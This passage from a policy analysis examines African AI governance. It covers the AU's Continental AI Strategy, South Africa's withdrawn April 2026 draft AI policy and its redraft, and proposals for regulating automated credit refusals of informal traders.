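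The alternative would start with existing law, as Adams recommends. South Africa's National Credit Act already entitles a rejected applicant to the main reason for the refusal and forbids scoring models based on prohibited grounds of discrimination. Section 71 of POPIA, the country's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Polity's *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026) calls that provision narrow, and a lender might avoid it by having an employee approve each score. Parliament could close the gap with an amendment.

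RIA's proposals would then add a community assessment before launch. A traders' association might point out that stock purchases and savings-club records are better evidence of a trader's income than a missing payslip. An oversight council could suspend the model if it kept rejecting good borrowers. Jonas Kgomo, a speaker at the conference, proposed a redress clause that would take effect once harm can be observed, which would help traders whose losses only became clear later.

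Treating the refusal as administrative action would be harder. South African administrative law mainly covers public power, so it would apply to a state loan fund but probably not to a private lender. Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act defines administrative action more broadly, so it can cover private decisions.

| | Copy of the EU's high-risk rules | RIA and GCG proposals combined |
|---|---|---|
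| Catches | Unsuitable training data before sale, if the provider tests honestly | Refusals that traders challenge; exclusion that their associations recognise |
| Misses | Traders who never apply; compensation; foreign control of data and profits | Errors invisible from outside; refusals that nobody challenges |
| Costs the regulator | Specialists who can read technical files and deal with a company abroad | Hearings, local assessments and a standing council, plus some of the same specialists |

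The combined proposals would probably cost the regulator more, though nobody seems to have published an estimate for either approach. They could also backfire. If the council suspended the model and no other lender served the traders, even those the model had correctly approved would lose their credit.

The 35% error rate would be hard to detect under either route. A rejected trader never gets to repay, so the lender has repayment records only for people it approved. A rule could require large lenders to publish refusal rates by type of income and approve a small random sample of the applicants their models reject. Traders could use these figures as evidence in a complaint, and a regulator with few engineers could read them without inspecting the model. The rule would fit into credit law, with or without risk tiers.

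### Whether "development" can restrain anyone

In *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* (Oxford Business Law Blog, 2026), Ugwumba argues that the concept of development is too vague to regulate with. Governments can invoke it both to welcome foreign technology and to warn against depending on it, so it gives officials no basis for refusing anything.

Ugwumba's main evidence is Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which describes AI as a "developmental equaliser". The strategy acknowledges guidance from a Google report that recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", and Google sells cloud services. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop that developed the strategy, and Google committed $2.1 million to support it. The strategy's map of the AI sector lists such companies as enablers and has no category for firms that the state regulates.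 Ugwumba argues that describing these arrangements as development makes a conflict of interest look like aid.

He also cites intellectual property, where the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted a Development Agenda. Reviewers later found that its impact "could not be determined", partly because members disagreed about what development meant.

He instead proposes specific, testable rules, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and people in equivalent domestic jobs. A longer version of the argument, Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, adds compulsory mental health care and independent safety audits for content moderators and data labellers. Kenyan workers labelled traumatic material for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, for as little as $1.32 an hour.

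The criticism of the strategies is convincing, but it doesn't show that their focus on development caused the problems. Strategies are usually vague, whatever their theme. "Risk" is just as vague until a legislature lists the risky uses. Kenya, for example, left "severe threats" undefined. Technology companies also lobbied hard over the EU AI Act, even though it wasn't presented as a development programme.

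African human rights law also has a counterexample, in which the African Commission used the right to development to condemn a government project. In a decision made public in 2010, it found that Kenya had violated that right of the Endorois, a community Kenya had evicted to create a game reserve. Kenya has been slow to comply, however, and the case was against a state, not a company. Telecoms regulators, too, have long attached measurable duties to licences, such as extending coverage to rural areas.

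Some of RIA's proposals pass Ugwumba's test, such as a council that can say no to a system by suspending it. RIA's call for "transformative AI value in the public interest" does not pass, because it gives a regulator nothing to enforce. For the Durban lender, a testable developmental rule might limit how far the refusal rate for traders could exceed the rate for salaried applicants with similar repayment records. Most of RIA's and GCG's aims still need to be turned into rules of this kind.

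### When industry asks for African rules

In October 2026 the telecoms group Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans published *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, a policy paper that uses much of the same language. According to *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent's realities* (Gibson, 2026), the paper bases regulation on human rights and dignity and recommends that governments take account of informal economies, many languages and weak infrastructure. It also recommends developing rules in phases, alongside the institutions that enforce them. *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) presents the proposal in its headline as a lighter rulebook than the EU's.

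Vodacom sells loans and mobile money as well as phone contracts, so it would have to obey many of these rules. Its interest doesn't make the paper wrong, but it does show that proposals called "African" and "rights-based" can differ greatly in how strict they are. The paper also suggests common risk classifications across African countries, which would spare a company operating in several of them from having its product classified differently in each. On that point, Vodacom is closer to the EU than some of RIA's writers are.

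Small firms have a better claim to lighter rules than large ones do. Angella Ndaka, a keynote speaker at RIA's conference, warned that Kenya's AI bill could overregulate start-ups while global technology companies escaped accountability. RIA's proposals would allow heavier duties for companies that control infrastructure or serve millions of people, such as Vodacom, than for start-ups.

RIA and Vodacom differ more over enforcement. RIA's fellows want binding instruments and a legal duty to make AI decisions traceable, so that a person can find out what went wrong and who is liable. *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa* (van Rooyen, 2026) covers a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis that likewise favours enforceable rules based on the constitution over voluntary principles.

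But the fellows concede that African governments struggle more with enforcement than with writing policy, which is Vodacom's best argument for phasing in the rules. A government could accept that argument and still put dates in the law. It could give people the right to an explanation and a human review straight away, because courts and data protection authorities can start hearing those cases now. It could then bring in technical audits once it has trained the auditors.

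## The African Union strategy and South Africa's policy drafts

The African Union (AU) has a strategy meant to guide its members' AI rules, and South Africa has drafted a policy that would divide much of AI oversight among its existing regulators. Neither document is legally binding, and neither rejects sorting AI by risk.

Ministers meeting in Accra adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in July 2024, about two weeks before the EU AI Act came into force. The strategy describes its approach as "people-centric, development-oriented and inclusive". Its summary lists five focus areas: benefiting from AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating across borders and attracting investment. The main text adds a sixth, governance and regulation. Most of the fifteen action areas concern using AI on farms and in clinics, schools and government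 offices, or providing the data, computers, skills and money needed to do so. Governance is the first action area, and ethical principles and technical safety standards are the tenth and eleventh.

The economic case for a developmental approach is shaky. The drafters cite an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to African economies, or 6% of the continent's GDP. Elsewhere they put that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44% of it. They also admit that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking. Governments that take this approach accept some risk for the sake of the gains, so they need better estimates of those gains.

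### Risk-based regulation without the EU's classes

The African Union's strategy contains only a few lines on how to classify AI systems. The African Union recommends "agile, forward-looking and risk-based regulations at national and regional levels", but the strategy doesn't sort systems into classes or attach duties to levels of risk. It lists the EU AI Act among the "emerging best practices" that African governance will consider, alongside a Canadian bill that has since stalled and British plans for regulation. The tiers in its proposed "multi-tiered governance approach" are layers of government activity, such as amending existing laws, filling gaps and doing research.

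The AU endorses risk-based regulation in general but leaves the EU's version optional. Both a Kenyan senator who wanted four risk classes and an opponent who wanted to start with consumer protection law could cite the strategy.

The strategy does group risks, but by kind:

- environmental risks, such as the energy and water that data centres use, and electronic waste;
- system-level risks, meaning bias and loss of privacy;
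- structural risks, including job losses, wider gender gaps and unequal access to AI;
- risks to African values, such as disinformation, foreign influence on democracy and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

This list includes several harms that the EU's tiers barely cover, such as lost jobs and electronic waste. But being on the list doesn't mean that anyone has a duty to prevent them. On jobs, for instance, the AU asks for a labour market study and a national policy on the transition. A government could deliver both without protecting any call-centre workers.

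### What the AU asks governments to do

The African Union wants governments to start by enforcing the laws they already have, such as those on data protection, competition, consumer rights and whistleblowing, and amending them where AI causes new harms. Governments would then look for gaps, for example in labour protection for gig workers, standards for buying AI with public money, and approval of AI as a medical device. The plan also includes national strategies, impact assessments and continuing research.

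This is very close to the cycle that Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) set out at about the same time, and the AU's acknowledgements list her as a contributor. GCG's *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), a notice announcing its longer response, says that Adams and the researcher Ayantola Alayande were "deeply involved" in the drafting and consultation. GCG is therefore partly assessing its own work when it praises the strategy as "distinctly rights-driven". It also identifies gaps in international partnerships and data governance, and cites Nigeria's AI strategy as a useful example of public-private partnership. Ugwumba later treated Google's role in Nigeria's strategy as a conflict of interest.

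GCG's description does fit some of the proposals. The AU wants independent institutions that can oversee AI, enforce standards and provide redress. It also wants public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, whom they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. These registers could work without risk classes. If a welfare office used software to flag suspected fraud, for example, a claimant could look up the software and learn where to object.

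The most unusual proposal is a regional AI Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems with significant effects on African societies. The EU AI Act has no equivalent, since it doesn't require companies to get permission to train a large model. But the strategy doesn't explain whether the board could refuse an application, or why a laboratory outside Africa would submit one.

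The AU strategy does not bind member states. The AU leaves it to each government to "domesticate" the strategy, meaning to turn it into national policy and law. Earlier in 2024, AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, had separately drafted a white paper and roadmap on AI regulation that proposed national AI councils and certification bodies. Those documents are also advisory, and ministers in Accra adopted the Commission's strategy instead.

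A treaty would bind the states that ratified it but would take much longer. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, in 2014, and the convention came into force only in June 2023. On that timetable, an AI treaty adopted in 2024 would take effect in 2033.

### Strategies are easier to count than results

The AU set aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies, an advisory board and fundraising. A review is due in 2027, and work on the core projects is to begin in 2028.

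National strategies are the easiest part for outsiders to check. The annex to the African Union text lists six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy in mid-2024, and Mwanaspoti later counted 16. The AU can't take all the credit for the increase, because the annex also lists ten other countries that were already working on AI policies or institutions.

A strategy also costs much less to produce than a working regulator, and Yilma and Wodajo found that few governments have followed their strategies with legislation. The 2027 review would be more informative if it counted public registers and complaints that led to a remedy, as well as strategies.

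### South Africa's first two documents

South Africa has more of the necessary institutions than most AU members, including a data protection authority, a human rights commission and experienced financial regulators. That makes it a good place to try regulating AI without a single EU-style law.

In August 2024 the government published the *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Framework for South Africa*, a short document that officials presented as a first step towards a full policy. Its aims were economic growth, social well-being and a leading position in AI innovation. Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) responded for RIA in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that the government needed clearer plans for implementing and integrating the framework. They noted that officials expected the process to end in either a national policy or an AI Act.

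The full draft followed in April 2026. Early accounts presented it as the opposite of the EU's approach. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) wrote in February that the government had chosen several sector regulators over a single AI regulator. TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) contrasted the plan with the Kenyan and Nigerian bills and reported that the plan relied on existing institutions "instead of creating a new regulator".

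The text published in the Government Gazette on 10 April doesn't support this. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) adopts a risk-based approach that categorises systems by potential harm, and says it "draws some inspiration from the European Union AI Act". Its timetable refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks, with the worst to be regulated first. It gives existing regulators a large part of the work, but also proposes seven new bodies, including an AI Regulatory Authority.

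| Body | New? | Main AI role in the April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| ICASA, the communications regulator | No | Telecoms and broadcasting; impact assessments for licensees' high-risk systems |
| Information Regulator | No | Personal data |
| Competition Commission | No | Fairness in digital markets |
| Reserve Bank and Financial Sector Conduct Authority | No | AI in finance |
| Human Rights Commission | No | Bias and compliance with human rights law |
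| AI Regulatory Authority | Yes | Compliance, audits and certificates |
| AI Ethics Board | Yes | Bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Ombudsperson | Yes | Challenges to AI decisions, and redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Yes | Compensation when nobody can establish who is liable |

A National AI Commission, a safety institute and a monitoring centre for public services make up the seven.

Under this draft, the Durban street trader whose loan application was rejected might be able to take the case to the financial regulators, the Information Regulator, the Human Rights Commission, the AI Regulatory Authority or the Ombudsperson. The draft lists the members of a forum that would coordinate regulators, but the list leaves out the National Credit Regulator, which enforces the National Credit Act, although it includes that regulator's parent ministry. The Ombudsperson could resolve much of this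 confusion by taking every complaint and passing it on, but the draft describes the office in one sentence.

The Superfund is a more original idea. The department modelled it on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured in crashes. The Superfund would fill a gap left by the EU AI Act, which gives no compensation to people harmed by an AI system. But the Road Accident Fund has a long history of deficits even though it receives a levy on every litre of fuel, and AI has no obvious equivalent of fuel that a government could tax.

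The draft also has some rights-based content. People affected by automated decisions would get a plain-language notice and a way to challenge the outcome, and every institution using AI would have to name an official or body accountable for it. The department compares four approaches: putting ethics first, regulating flexibly, concentrating on economic growth, and aligning with global standards. It admits that aligning with global standards might put competitiveness ahead of local needs and stall efforts to address historical inequality. It avoids choosing among the four by concluding that a combination of them all would be ideal. It mentions the "just AI approach" that RIA has developed only briefly, as something to consider later.

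The department planned to finish the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks in the timetable's first year, 2025/26. That financial year ended on 31 March 2026, before the draft policy came out.

### The withdrawal

The public had until 10 June to comment, but the draft lasted barely two weeks. The news site News24 discovered that the draft's reference list included academic sources that didn't exist. At least six of the 67 entries were fictitious, probably because someone had used an AI system to write them and nobody had checked. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports him saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility.

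Formally withdrawing the draft policy took longer. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported the cabinet's decision on 5 June, and ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the notice of withdrawal to 12 June, two days after comments were due to close.

Malatsi didn't withdraw the draft because of its risk levels, sector regulators or seven new bodies, so the withdrawal isn't evidence against either the EU's approach or the South African one. It does raise doubts about capacity, because a department that can't check 67 references would struggle to check a company's technical file under any model of regulation. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) had placed the draft among the responses to the AU's call for national policies, so the AU also lost a prominent example.

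### The lighter redraft

In May Malatsi appointed an independent panel to review the policy. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it, and Alison Gillwald of RIA is a member. By July the government planned instead to provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy, according to *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026).

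The change is smaller than the headline suggests, because the April draft also expected sectors to write their own strategies. It matters more whether the panel keeps the draft's risk levels, duty to notify people, Ombudsperson and Superfund. If it drops those and keeps only the guidelines, a trader with a complaint will have no rights beyond those in existing law.

Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) gave January 2027 as the target for public comment on the revised policy. By late October, that date had slipped. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft was now due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. Whitehead (2026) added in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the text would stay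 unpublished until the cabinet approved it.

### Olorunju's case for binding rules

Nokuthula Olorunju, an attorney and research fellow at RIA, argues in her 2026 University of Cape Town doctoral thesis that existing legislation, voluntary principles and self-regulation aren't enough. Principles lack the force of law, and companies that regulate themselves can pick whichever commitments suit them. She also worries that overlapping jurisdictions leave people unsure which body is responsible and give companies gaps to exploit. She doesn't discuss the redraft, but TechCentral notes that her conclusions conflict with it.

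She proposes instead a hybrid based on the constitution. Existing regulators would keep part of the work, with proper resources and clearer mandates, and an interdisciplinary body would oversee AI as a whole. Developers and deployers would have to show that they met human rights standards throughout a system's life, and the public would have a process for complaints.

In outline, this is closer to the withdrawn draft than to the lighter one, though Olorunju would probably object to seven new bodies, because she warns against duplicating structures. She also doesn't want to import an American or European model wholesale. She sees danger in both haste and delay. She told her university that South Africa has gained from watching other countries, but that waiting too long could lead to "copy-and-paste" laws with no connection to local conditions. A government that spends years on guidelines may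 eventually face a scandal and copy whatever complete statute is available, probably the EU's.

The new oversight body she proposes would need money and specialists, and a weak one would add to the confusion she describes. She advises starting with what a country can realistically implement. In South Africa, that could mean deciding which regulator handles complaints about automated decisions before creating a new body.

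### Existing regulators in the meantime

One clear advantage of relying on existing bodies is that they outlasted the draft. The Information Regulator can still apply POPIA's limits on automated decisions, and a rejected borrower can still ask for the main reason under the National Credit Act. If Kenya's Senate drops its AI bill, Kenyans will keep their data protection law. A government can build on these protections while it debates other AI rules.

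The April draft also shows that regulating by sector still requires classifying systems by risk. ICASA was to require impact assessments for "high-risk systems", so someone would have had to define them for telecoms, and the financial regulators would have had to do the same for banks. Each regulator could have drawn on knowledge of its own industry, which the EU's legislators lacked for many of the uses they listed, but two regulators might have classified the same software differently.

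No one yet knows whether South Africa's regulators could do this well. With no policy in force, they have no new powers or money, and the record of a well-run bank regulator is little evidence of how a poorer agency would cope. Decisions under POPIA's existing rule on automated processing would be better evidence than another draft, because they would show whether a regulator can obtain the facts from a company and make it change a system.

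Parliament may act before the cabinet does. In November the officials redrafting the policy told its communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on it, and Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reported that MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act. Such an Act could differ from the EU's by being a short law that sets out what each existing regulator must do about AI and by when.
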